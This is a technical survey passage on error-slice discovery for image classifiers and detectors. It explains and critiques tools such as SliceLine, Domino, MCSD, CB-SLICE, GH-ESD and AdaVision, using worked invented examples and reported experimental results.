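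No slice can score above zero when the weight α is 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced and list as the default in their pseudocode. At that setting, the score equals ½ × (*n* / *n*ₛ) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), and the share cannot exceed 1. Most of their experiments use 0.95. Even then, a slice needs more than about 5% of all errors to score above zero, and at 0.9 it needs more than 11%. A developer looking for rare cases should therefore set α very close to 1. They may also need to lower the minimum slice size, because SliceLine's default of 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, would exclude the 20 men with lipstick.

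SliceLine uses the score to shorten the search. A slice's error rate can rise or fall as conditions are added, but its total error can only fall or stay the same. SliceLine uses the sizes and errors of the parent slices to calculate the highest score that a narrower slice could reach. It skips the narrower slice if that score is zero or less, or too low to make the list of best slices found so far. Unlike Slice Finder, it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices down to the depth searched. On a census dataset that Chung and colleagues had also used, no run took longer than 68 seconds. But Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on datasets with strongly correlated columns, because slices stayed large as conditions were added. Image tags can cause the same problem when attributes overlap, as "pose" and "is sitting" do in HiBug2's list for pose estimation.

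### From a thousand slices to a short list

A thorough search returns more slices than anyone will read. For a ResNet18 classifier on five classes of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices, counting only those with three attributes and a performance gap of at least 20 points. It found 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. The validation set had 4,250 images, and Chen and colleagues give ResNet18's accuracy as 71.2% in a separate user study. If that accuracy also applies to the validation set, ResNet18 made about 1,200 errors, so HiBug2 found almost as many error slices as there were errors. For the smallest of four pose-estimation models, it found 11,357 error slices from 7,057 images.

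The numbers are so high because each image belongs to many slices. One misclassified bear falls into 120 three-attribute slices when there are ten attributes, and 9,880 when there are 40. A single fault can therefore appear on the list under many descriptions.

Chen and colleagues tested whether overlapping slices share a fault. They fine-tuned ResNet18 on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, which were one of its error slices. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. On error slices that shared one of its tags, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.2%, and on the other error slices it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. The gain on the overlapping slices is small and comes from one experiment, but it supports treating such slices as related until there is a reason to separate them.

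#### Ranking

HiBug2 ranks slices by accuracy, lowest first. This puts severe failures at the top, along with many tiny slices whose accuracy is low by chance. Slice Finder favours large slices with short descriptions, so it can rank a mild problem above a severe one.

Another measure is the number of extra errors, which is how many more errors the model makes on a slice than it would at its overall error rate. In the lipstick example, the overall rate is 8.4%, so the model would make 8.4 errors on 100 women without lipstick. It makes 40, which is 31.6 extra. The slice of all women has 18.0 extra errors, and the slice of men with lipstick has 12.3. This measure is easier to explain than a weighted score, and it doesn't need α.

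#### Merging

Ranking alone leaves overlapping slices next to each other. In the census data, Slice Finder's top three slices were married people living with a civilian spouse (14,065 people), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). Slice Finder removes a slice if a broader version with fewer of the same conditions is already on the list, but it keeps both "husband" and "married", which describe mostly the same people. Chung and colleagues left merging such slices to future work.

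Pastor and colleagues' results for COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, have the same problem. The three groups with the most excess false negatives, each with an increase of 30.2 percentage points, were all people over 45 with the same type of charge. They differed only in a third condition, which was being white, having no prior offences, or having one to three prior offences.

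One way to merge slices is to pick the highest-ranked one, set its images aside, recalculate the accuracy of the other slices on what remains, and repeat. In the lipstick example, "women without lipstick" ranks first by extra errors. Without those 100 photos, the model's accuracy is 95.1% overall and 95.0% on the remaining women, so "all women", which had been second, drops off the list. Accuracy on "men with lipstick" stays at 30%. With those photos set aside too, the model is right on 96.6% of the remaining 880. The two slices contain 54 of the 84 errors.

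The same calculation helps in choosing between a broad description and a narrow one. In the version with eye makeup, removing the 40 women who wear eye makeup leaves 60 women without lipstick, and the model scores 93% on them. The failure is therefore in the narrower group, women without lipstick who wear eye makeup. If the model had scored 60% on the other women too, eye makeup would be irrelevant and the broader description would be better.

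This procedure assigns all the shared images to whichever slice comes first. If a detector fails both at night and in snow, and most of the snowy photos were taken at night, the "snow" slice may disappear once the night photos are set aside. Listing merged slices under the one that absorbed them is safer than deleting them.

Pastor and colleagues measure how much each tag in a slice matters by dividing the gap among its tags using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's result among its members. Each tag gets the average change in the gap that it causes, taken over every order in which the tags could be added. For men with lipstick, adding "male" first changes the gap by −3.6 points, because the model does better on men than overall. Adding it after "lipstick" changes the gap by 61.9 points, so the average is 29.2. "Lipstick" gets the other 32.4 points of the 61.6-point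 gap, so the description needs both tags. For COMPAS, the model had a very high false-positive rate on men under 25 with more than three prior offences, but "male" contributed little to it, so a developer could drop that word.

#### What to read first

Some tools let people make these choices on screen. Slice Finder plots each slice by size and effect size, so large and severe slices stand out, and a slider changes the threshold. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a newer tool for tabular data that lets users re-rank groups by measures such as error rate or coverage. A map shows which groups overlap and which data they leave out. In a study with 13 data scientists, participants used it to pick groups that were distinct from one another and together covered most of the cases of interest. The study observed how people used the tool, so it doesn't establish that their models improved.

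A developer could start with perhaps five merged slices with the most extra errors, to catch common failures, and five with the largest gaps, to catch rare ones like men with lipstick. Neither measure accounts for harm, so a slice of untreated patients or of pedestrians at night should move up even if it contains few errors. Before acting on a slice, the developer should look at its images, both the errors and the correct predictions, because wrong tags can make a slice look better or worse than it is.

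## Grouping errors without attribute labels

Slice-then-tag methods group the images first and then look for words to describe each group, so a developer doesn't have to guess in advance that gender or lighting matters. They differ in which embedding they use and how they group errors.

### How Domino groups and describes errors

Domino uses CLIP's joint embedding of images and text. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs but probably represents specialised images poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar embeddings on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

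Ordinary clustering in this space groups images that look alike, whether or not the model gets them right. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the model's loss on each image to its embedding as one extra number often failed to fix this, probably because the embedding's many other numbers outweigh the loss.

Domino fits a mixture model instead, which treats the data as coming from several clusters and estimates the properties of each. A cluster has a typical embedding, a spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predicted labels. The fitting procedure adjusts these properties to make this sum as large as possible:

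Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × [P(*y*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)]ᵞ

Here *i* runs over the images and *j* over the clusters. P(*j*) is the cluster's share of the data, *z*ᵢ is the image's embedding, *y*ᵢ is its true label and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. At γ = 0, images are grouped only by similarity, while at high values, images with the same kind of mistake end up together even if they look less alike.

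In an invented example, a model labels a photo of a man wearing lipstick "no lipstick", and the photo could belong to either of two equally large clusters. Cluster A is mostly mistakes like this one, and 90% of its images have the true label "lipstick" and 90% have the prediction "no lipstick". Cluster B is mostly men without lipstick, and 5% of its images have the true label "lipstick" and 95% have the prediction "no lipstick". The photo's embedding fits B 1,000 times better, but its label and prediction together fit A about 17 times better. At γ = 1, the odds are 59 to 1 that the photo belongs to B. At γ = 3, they are 5 to 1 in favor of A, and at γ = 10, about two billion to one in favor of A. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, and they advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

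Domino fits 25 clusters, including some on which the model does well. It returns those where the proportions of true labels and predicted labels differ most. In the invented lipstick data, every man with lipstick has the label "lipstick", but the model predicts it for only 30% of them. The true and predicted proportions differ by 0.7 for each of the two classes, so this group would score 1.4 out of a possible 2. Women without lipstick would score 0.8. A cluster with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would score zero, because the errors cancel out. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one with images that mostly share the same true label and prediction.

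To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of men with lipstick, the subtraction should remove what all lipstick photos share and leave what distinguishes the men. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match. For celebrity photos, a language model generated the phrases by filling in about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". For general photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of".

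In tests on models with planted failures, the top phrase for a cluster named the planted group, or a synonym for it, in 35% to 41% of the natural-image cases, depending on the type of failure. One of the top ten phrases did so in 49% to 57%. The method always returns a top phrase, so even a cluster with no common feature gets a description.

### Other embeddings and objectives

*The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches for one high-loss region at a time instead of dividing up the whole embedding space. It uses the final hidden layer of the model under test as the embedding, so it needs no second model. Each image gets a weight, which is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. Spotlight moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum (2% of the dataset in the image experiments). Without that minimum, the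 region could shrink to the single worst mistake. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on different embeddings of natural images, CLIP beat the trained classifier's own final layer by nearly 15 percentage points, measured by the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the planted group. The gap was much smaller for failures caused by a correlation, probably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it. BiT, an embedding learned without text, did as well as CLIP on the trained models, so the link to language may matter more for describing slices than for finding them.

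PlaneSpot compresses the embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in its prediction, and fits a mixture model to the result. With so few dimensions, the similarity between images is less likely to outweigh the confidence in the grouping. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found PlaneSpot competitive with earlier methods, and often better, on models with known failures. It did worst of four methods in later tests by Yu and colleagues, so its ranking seems to depend heavily on the test.

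FACTS, which Yenamandra and colleagues introduced in 2023, amplifies a model's biases before looking for slices. The invented lipstick classifier shows why this could help. It makes 84 errors, spread over all four combinations of gender and lipstick. If training pushed it to rely on gender alone, it would make 120 errors, all on women without lipstick and men with lipstick, the two groups that contradict the shortcut. Amplification should work best for spurious features, because a rare case has no correlation to amplify.

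Yu and colleagues' own method, MCSD, makes coherence part of what it maximises. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. The compactness of a slice is the average number of an image's ten neighbours that are also in the slice, so it can range from 0 to 10. MCSD gives each image a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and maximises:

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

Here *l*ᵢ is the model's loss on image *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is one of image *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards choosing images with high loss, the second rewards choosing neighbours together, and λ sets the balance between them. The images with the highest weights form the slice.

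Yu and colleagues tried this on a model that detects blond hair, using photos of blond people. The model's accuracy on these photos was 76.4%. With λ at 0, the slice had an accuracy of 27.8% and a compactness of 2.9. With λ at 2, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness was 8.1, so the slice was much more coherent and only slightly less severe.

The developer has to set the slice size in advance. In this experiment it was 5% of the 3,056 validation photos of blond people, or about 153. Konforti and colleagues counted 182 men among the 3,056, so the setting suited that group well. If the model had failed on a group of 15, MCSD would have had to add about 138 other photos to fill the slice.

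MCSD needs only the loss on each image, so it also works for tasks other than classification. On a detector for driving scenes, it found worse performance on pedestrians and traffic lights at night. Domino and PlaneSpot need class predictions, so Yu and colleagues could not compare MCSD with them on this task.

### What a fixed attribute list would miss

Clustering can find failures that nobody listed in advance. The photos in the blond-hair experiment come from CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Among people without blond hair, MCSD found a slice of women whose photos looked vintage, as if taken in the twentieth century. The model classified 75.7% of these photos correctly, compared with 98.2% of all photos of people without blond hair. CelebA has no attribute for vintage photos, so a search over its 40 attributes could not have identified this slice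 as vintage photos.

Spotlight also found unexpected groups. In a model that rates product reviews as positive or negative, it found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had only learned from English. In a gender classifier, it found faces in profile, although the dataset recorded only age, race and gender. d'Eon and colleagues also looked at the individual reviews with the highest losses. Almost all of them had wrong labels, so sorting by loss would have missed the Spanish reviews.

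A better list of attributes could have covered these cases. For example, HiBug2 might propose "photo style" after comparing some of the images. When clustering suggests a pattern, a developer can also add it as an attribute, tag every image and measure the accuracy.

### Whether a cluster has one meaning

An embedding records many features at once. Two photos of men wearing lipstick may be far apart because one was taken on a dark stage and the other in a studio, while a photo of a woman in the same studio may be close to the second. In the HiBug paper, Chen and colleagues object to clustering embeddings because entangled features can produce clusters with no single meaning, and captions for those clusters can be nonsense. Their evidence is a visualisation, which can show that the problem occurs but not how often.

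Yu and colleagues' measurements give a better idea of its size. They calculated how widely the embeddings of different groups in CelebA are scattered:

| Group | Variance of embeddings |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 42.9 |
| Men | 42.5 |
| Blond people | 36.2 |
| Blond men | 39.6 |

Men are scattered almost as widely as everyone, so nearly all the variation among them comes from other features. Blond men are more scattered than blond people overall, even though they share one more feature. A method that looks for tight, round clusters would have difficulty finding blond men.

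Finding the group is still possible. Compactness, which counts neighbours instead of measuring distance from a centre, was higher for every narrower group that Yu and colleagues checked. All the photos they sampled from MCSD's slice of blond people showed men. More than half of those from Domino's slice also did, but Yu and colleagues thought a person would have trouble seeing the pattern there.

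In 886 tests with planted failures, an average of 61% of MCSD's top ten images belonged to the planted group when the failure came from rare examples, and 47% when it came from a correlation. Domino came second, about 9 and 11 percentage points lower. Some of the other images may belong to real failures that nobody planted, but the objection is at least partly right, because even the best of the four methods often returned a mixture.

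For correlation failures in natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues got better results by sorting images by true label and prediction, which requires no embedding, than by using Domino's clustering. The invented lipstick data shows how this can happen. The model wrongly predicts "lipstick" for 50 people, 40 of whom are women, so a developer looking through those photos would soon notice the pattern. Among the 34 people whose lipstick the model missed, only 14 are men, so the pattern would be much harder to see.

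### CB-SLICE: clustering by the model's own concepts

CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., ICML 2026) replaces the general embedding with one in which each dimension has a name. It works only on concept bottleneck models, in which a concept encoder predicts concepts such as "medium size" or "black bill" and a label predictor uses them to predict the class. In an intervention, a developer changes the value of a concept and sees how the predicted label changes.

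CB-SLICE starts with the validation images that the model misclassified and looks for the concepts most likely to be responsible. It gives each concept a score:

score = (1 − *c*) × *D*(*ŷ*₀, *ŷ*) + *c* × *D*(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*)

Here *c* is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, *ŷ* is the model's current set of class probabilities, and *ŷ*₀ and *ŷ*₁ are the class probabilities after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each true class, CB-SLICE averages each concept's scores over the misclassified images and keeps the highest-scoring concepts, ten per class in the experiments.

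Suppose a model wrongly calls a bird a waterbird with 90% probability, and that would fall to 30% if "medium size" were absent. The divergence between the two predictions is about 1.03. The label predictors in the experiments receive a yes or no for each concept, so setting "medium size" to present would change nothing if the encoder already marks it as present. If the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 70%, its score is 0.3 × 1.03, or 0.31. At 99%, the score is only 0.01, although an error in the concept would affect the label prediction just as much. The score is higher for concepts that affect the label and that the encoder predicts with low confidence, so it could miss a concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence. On bird photos, though, Konforti and colleagues got clearly better slices with the selected concepts than with all of them.

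Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their concept logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50% becomes 0 and one of 99% becomes 4.6. The method fits a mixture model, as Domino does, but adds two classifiers that try to infer an image's true concepts and its predicted concepts from its slice. Training the classifiers and the clusters together encourages each slice to contain images with the same concepts and the same mistakes about them. The user sets the number of slices, which was between 7 and 16 in the experiments. Konforti and colleagues suggest increasing it until the training loss stops improving.

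To explain a slice, CB-SLICE intervenes on each concept again, this time measuring how much the change affects an image's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts with the largest effects become the slice's keywords. For each keyword, CB-SLICE also reports whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent and whether that prediction was right.

A slice's keywords can show where in the model an error arose. In one experiment, a model had to add two handwritten digits and gave 5 instead of 6 for a slice of images showing two 3s. The keywords showed that it had read the right-hand 3 as a 2. In other slices, all the keywords were correct but the label was still wrong, so the error came from the label predictor. Konforti and colleagues found that this usually happened when a combination of concepts was rare in training.

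Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the slices by a score between 0 and 1:

informativeness = ρ × ½ × [agreement + (1 + similarity) / 2]

Agreement is 1 if the model gives every image in the slice the same wrong label, and it falls as the wrong labels vary more. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the images' logits and the centre of the slice. The factor ρ lowers the scores of small slices, so a developer who cares about rare cases should read further down the list.

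The ranking doesn't include an error rate, because the slices contain only errors. A developer still has to count how many images with the same concepts the model classified correctly. For one slice of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the keywords included a lake background and "medium size". Konforti and colleagues checked the whole dataset and found that the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds photographed over water, so the background alone did not explain the failure. About 94% of the images labelled "medium size" showed waterbirds, so a wrong size prediction was very misleading.

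### CB-SLICE's results

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error slices. The slices are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, cats outdoors and dogs indoors in MetaShift, and groups such as blond men in CelebA. In MNIST-Sum, the digit task, they made one pair of digits rare and coloured most examples of another pair red. The table shows two measures for models that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards. Precision is the share of a slice's top ten images that belong to the known group, and purity is the same share for the whole slice.

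| Dataset | CB-SLICE precision | Best other precision | CB-SLICE purity | Best other purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 (Domino) | 0.70 | 0.25 (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 (Domino) | 0.66 | 0.51 (HiBug2) |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.83 (GEORGE) | 0.76 | 0.69 (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.50 (HiBug2) | 0.90 | 0.56 (HiBug2) |

GEORGE, a 2020 method, clusters each class separately. CB-SLICE's precision ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 when the models learned concepts and labels together.

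The comparison favours CB-SLICE, because it clusters only misclassified images while the other methods cluster all of them. The published accuracies and group sizes for Waterbirds imply about 115 errors in 3,696 validation images. The two known groups account for about 44% of the errors but only 5% of the images. Just sorting the errors by true class would give an average purity of nearly 0.6, because about 90% of the misclassified landbirds were on water and about 27% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land. CB-SLICE scored 0.70 and the best of the other methods 0.25, so most of the difference could come from discarding the correct predictions.

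Konforti and colleagues helped HiBug2 by giving it the correct concept labels. They also put it at a disadvantage by having it search all classes together, which they did because separate searches produced very small slices. Each known group in Waterbirds is a combination of a class and a background, so a slice such as "lake" would mix landbirds with waterbirds.

### Should explanations come from the debugged model?

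Konforti and colleagues argue that they should, and one of their tests shows how another model's description can mislead. They ran two captioning methods on a slice of women whom the model had misclassified. Domino's captioning step attributed the errors to "man", and Bias-to-Text attributed them to "native". A developer who believed either would probably collect the wrong data.

CB-SLICE's keywords are more closely tied to the prediction, because the model predicts the label from the concepts alone. They can show that the encoder got a bird's size wrong, but not why. The Waterbirds images are cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the model was right on 99.9% of landbirds on land but only 81.9% of those on water. The water may therefore have caused the size error, in which case "medium size" would reflect the familiar background shortcut.

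CB-SLICE also needs a list of concepts and training labels for them. It can't use "vintage photo" as a keyword if nobody put it on the list, so it has the same weakness as methods that rely on a fixed list of attributes. Waterbirds and CelebA already had suitable labels. For MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts, which reintroduced an outside model and its possible biases.

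The largest cost is that the developer must build a different kind of model, and in these experiments the concept bottleneck models usually did worse on the known error slices than ordinary networks:

| Group | Ordinary network | Concepts first, then labels | Concepts and labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
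| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Konforti and colleagues point out that other concept bottleneck models are closing the accuracy gap, and that developers can build one on top of an existing network. But if a company deploys the ordinary network and builds a concept bottleneck model only to debug it, the explanations describe the concept bottleneck model, and some of the failures may not exist in the deployed network. The argument for taking explanations from the model being debugged is therefore strongest when people will use the concept bottleneck model itself.

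## Searching interactively and beyond the validation set

A debugging tool can miss a failure because nobody proposed the right attribute, or because the validation set has too few examples of it. Someone who knows the task can often suggest what to look for, so several tools let a person guide the search. Some also search for images outside the validation set to fill its gaps.

### Checking and editing tags in HiBug

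Chen and colleagues built an interface for checking and changing HiBug's results. For each attribute, a histogram shows how many images have each tag. The user can add or edit attributes in the panel next to it. Another view plots the images as dots on a map of the embedding space, where the user can look at particular failures and click on a dot to see that image's tags.

The histograms help developers catch tagging mistakes. In the earlier helmet example, the tagger tagged 67 of 1,000 images as showing helmets, although only 20 did. A developer who knows helmets are rare in the data might find 67 suspicious and look at the images. A histogram of ages with separate bars for "young", "teens" and "12" would show that the tags need merging.

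The map is probably less helpful for finding groups, because images that share a feature can lie far apart in an embedding. It works better for someone who already has one puzzling failure and wants to see similar images.

Chen and colleagues recommend the interface to users who know their task well, but they didn't test whether it helps developers find more failures. The HiBug2 paper reports a study in which four practitioners looked for error slices in a bear classifier with both versions of the tool. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence of its slices, the range of attributes, the usefulness of the results and the overall experience. This is weak evidence, because four people choosing at random would all pick HiBug2 on a given question one time in 16. The practitioners' preferences also may not reflect how well each version helped them find errors.

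### Building hypotheses in VLSlice and GH-ESD

Some interactive tools don't need a table of tags. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) lets users build sets of similar images from an unlabelled collection and see whether a vision-language model treats each set consistently. In one task, which concerned the words "person" and "CEO", participants made sets of people in suits and sets of people of colour. The tool's score was positive for the people in suits, negative for the people of colour, and about zero for a set of cameras. Because the images have no labels, the score shows a difference in the model's behaviour, and a person has to judge whether that difference is an error.

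The tool that Zhang and colleagues built around GH-ESD starts with descriptions in words. Its main screen shows a gallery of the dataset beside a chat window, where the user discusses the task with a language model that proposes hypotheses such as "bicycle at night". The user can also retrieve images through the chat. The user then submits the most promising hypotheses for checking, which runs in the background while another screen lists the progress of each check. When a check finishes, the user sees a graph of the model's accuracy or error rate against how well the examples fit the hypothesis.

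Checking 1,000 images with the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL takes about 10 seconds on a single graphics processor, so selecting hypotheses by hand mostly saves the developer time reading results. But the developer may reject a true hypothesis because it sounds unlikely. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the tool with screenshots but ran their experiments on a fully automatic version, so they did not measure how much the person contributes.

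### Tying a hypothesis to part of an image

GH-ESD works on single objects, which matters for detectors because one photo can contain many objects. Suppose a detector finds nine uncovered faces in a group photo but misses a tenth behind a coffee mug. It is right on 90% of the faces, so the photo as a whole looks like a mild failure. Scoring each face separately assigns the whole error to the face behind the mug.

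The method first lists regions to check, including objects the model detected, objects it missed, places where it detected something that wasn't there, and areas where it outlined an object incorrectly. If the failure could involve the whole scene, the region is the entire image.

The hypotheses come from two sources. A language model lists situations that would make the task hard, working from the task description alone. Separately, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images. The language model then picks out recurring attributes and values, such as "occlusion: by person" and "occlusion: by car", and rewrites them as full descriptions.

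To match a hypothesis to a region, GH-ESD gives Qwen2.5-VL the image, the description and the coordinates of a box or a point, and asks whether that region matches the description. Instead of using only the answer, it converts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a score:

score = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

Here *z*_yes and *z*_no are the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers. The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.88 when the "yes" logit is 2 higher. In one comparison, this score reached a precision of 0.47, against 0.23 when the model had to state a number itself and 0.18 when it could also answer "not sure".

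GH-ESD then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list, fitting a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the error rate would rise by only 10 percentage points over the whole range from 0.5 to 1.

Taking the steepest window makes the test easy to pass by chance when windows are small. Suppose five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model is wrong only on the last. That one mistake produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues discard windows with fewer than about five regions, which wouldn't prevent this. They also tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. It did about as well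 at separating true hypotheses from false ones, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77. Both versions test for a rise in errors, so either could reject a group on which the model fails 60% of the time at every score.

In the paper's examples, GH-ESD confirmed that a detector failed on dumpsters that look like trucks and on suitcases that won't close. It rejected the hypothesis that the detector fails on very distant cars, because the errors showed no consistent trend. For cars mostly hidden by trees, there were too few examples to decide. Better matching can't fix that, because the developer needs more pictures of cars behind trees.

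Matching by region seems to help. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best-matching faces belonged to the right group, compared with six when GH-ESD scored whole images. This result covers only one hypothesis, but the language model and vision-language model were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from using regions.

### AdaVision's two loops

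*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presented AdaVision, which searches for new images instead of relying on a validation set. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching photos from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. It has one loop for finding failures within a topic and another for finding new topics.

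The first loop begins with CLIP, which turns the topic into an embedding and finds the images closest to it. AdaVision runs the model under test on these images and shows the results. The user marks some of the images "pass", "fail" or "off-topic". Off-topic images include retrieval mistakes and pictures that would never come up when people use the model.

In the next round, AdaVision looks for images that resemble the failures as well as matching the words. It picks up to three of the labelled images at random, with each image's chance of selection proportional to:

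weight = 1 − *y* × *s*

Here *y* is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and *s* is the model's confidence in its prediction. A failure with 90% confidence gets a weight of 1.9, a failure with 40% confidence gets 1.4, and a pass with 90% confidence gets 0.1. If these are the only three images, their chances of being drawn first are 56%, 41% and 3%. AdaVision averages the chosen images' embeddings with random weights, then picks a random point between that average and the topic's embedding. It retrieves the images nearest to that point and removes any too similar to those the user has already seen.

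AdaVision includes the topic's embedding in its search to keep the results on topic. If it searched only for images similar to a snowy stop sign that the model had missed, it might return snowy streets without any signs. Searching only for the topic's words would keep returning ordinary stop signs.

AdaVision also trains two small classifiers on the user's labels, which takes less than a second. One predicts which new images are failures and the other predicts which are off-topic. Likely failures go to the top of the list and likely off-topic images to the bottom, so the user can soon skip most of the images the model handles correctly.

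The second loop suggests what to test next. AdaVision fills in templates such as "List some unexpected places to see a [label]" and sends them to GPT-3. It then combines the answers with the topics that have produced the most failures so far and asks GPT-3 for more suggestions. The user chooses which ones to explore, so a few silly suggestions do little harm.

### Stop signs in two rounds

Users in the AdaVision study found that Google's Cloud Vision detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how a user could discover this failure.

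| Round | Photos labelled | Off-topic | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "stop sign" | 20 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 2: "stop sign", steered by the failures | 20 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

In round 1, the detector finds 16 of the 18 stop signs. The two it misses both have snow on them, which could be a coincidence. Some commercial detectors don't output a confidence score, in which case AdaVision sets it to 1 for every image. Failures then have a weight of 2 and passes a weight of 0, so round 2 starts from the two snowy signs.

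Many of the photos in round 2 show snow, and the detector misses 7 of 17 signs. The user now has a reason to rename the topic "stop sign partly covered by snow". With nine failures in total, the user could move on to a new topic, and GPT-3 might suggest stop signs in fog or behind branches.

AdaVision retrieved images similar to the earlier failures and showed the likeliest failures first, so the seven failures out of 17 don't mean that the detector misses 41% of snowy stop signs. To estimate the failure rate, the user should retrieve a new set of photos using only the description and label all those that fit it.

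Gao and colleagues tested 30 topics from AdaVision sessions with an image classifier. They retrieved new photos using each topic's name, left out any that the users had seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. The classifier failed on an average of 28.5% of these photos, far more than on the groups that Domino found. It failed on 1.3% of photos retrieved with only the object's name. The topics therefore describe real weaknesses on web photos, even though the original searches favoured failures.

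### AdaVision's user study

Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested the classifier ViT-H/14 on bananas and brooms, and another 16 tested Cloud Vision on bicycles and stop signs. The other eight tested the captioning model OFA-Huge on scenes that a visually impaired person might encounter in a kitchen or a primary school. These models date from 2022 or earlier. Google can change Cloud Vision at any time, so the failures in the study may not exist in the current version.

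Each person did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a simpler version. The simpler version retrieved images and ran the model on them, but it searched only by topic name, didn't suggest topics and didn't predict which images were failures. People tested a different category in each round, and the researchers randomised the order.

The classifier failed only if it named none of the objects in the picture, and the detector failed only if it found none of the stop signs or bicycles. A topic counted as a bug once the user had found eight failures in it for the detector, or ten for the other two models.

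| Result | Full AdaVision | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Found two or more bugs | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

People found close to twice as many failures with the full version, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models. Some of the failures suggest spurious features. ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen counter and "cauldron" for images with a witch's hat. OFA-Huge misidentified oven mitts and musical instruments held near the mouth.

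The comparison is fair to the simpler version, which had the same images and search engine. But the researchers switched off three features at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. A separate experiment tested the steered search alone on 12 broad topics, with 100 images for each topic and method. The steered search also found more failures than searching by name, mainly after the first few had turned up. One of the researchers labelled all the images in this experiment.

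GPT-3's suggestions also seem to have been useful, since 24 of the 34 people who tried them said they helped. Still, 12 of the 40 participants found no bug with the full tool. The threshold was also based on the number of failures, regardless of their share of the images, and each participant judged which images were failures. One weakness of the difficulty ratings is that participants could tell which version had more features.

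Newer vision-language models could take over some of the labelling. GH-ESD already uses one to check whether a region matches a description. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding failures at scale will probably require people to work more closely with automatic tools, because no tool is guaranteed to propose every relevant hypothesis.

### Predicting error slices with HiBug2

HiBug2 can also suggest slices on which a model may fail without having found errors there, because GPT drafts the lists of tags before processing the data. For example, a list can include "snow" even if no validation image shows any.

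One method, tag substitution, starts from the error slices that HiBug2 has found. It replaces one tag in a slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute, according to CLIP's text embeddings. For example, if a classifier fails on sitting white teddy bears, the new slice might be sitting cream teddy bears. For a yes-or-no attribute, the only real alternative is the opposite, so the method could change "partly hidden: yes" to "partly hidden: no" and remove the cause of the failure.

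The other method uses GPT to predict difficult combinations from the list of attributes and tags. For classification, GPT is given two classes and prompted for combinations that would make one look like the other. GPT has no information about the model's errors, so its predictions for two different bear classifiers would be based on the same information. The method is therefore better suited to finding what makes a task hard than to finding the faults of one model.

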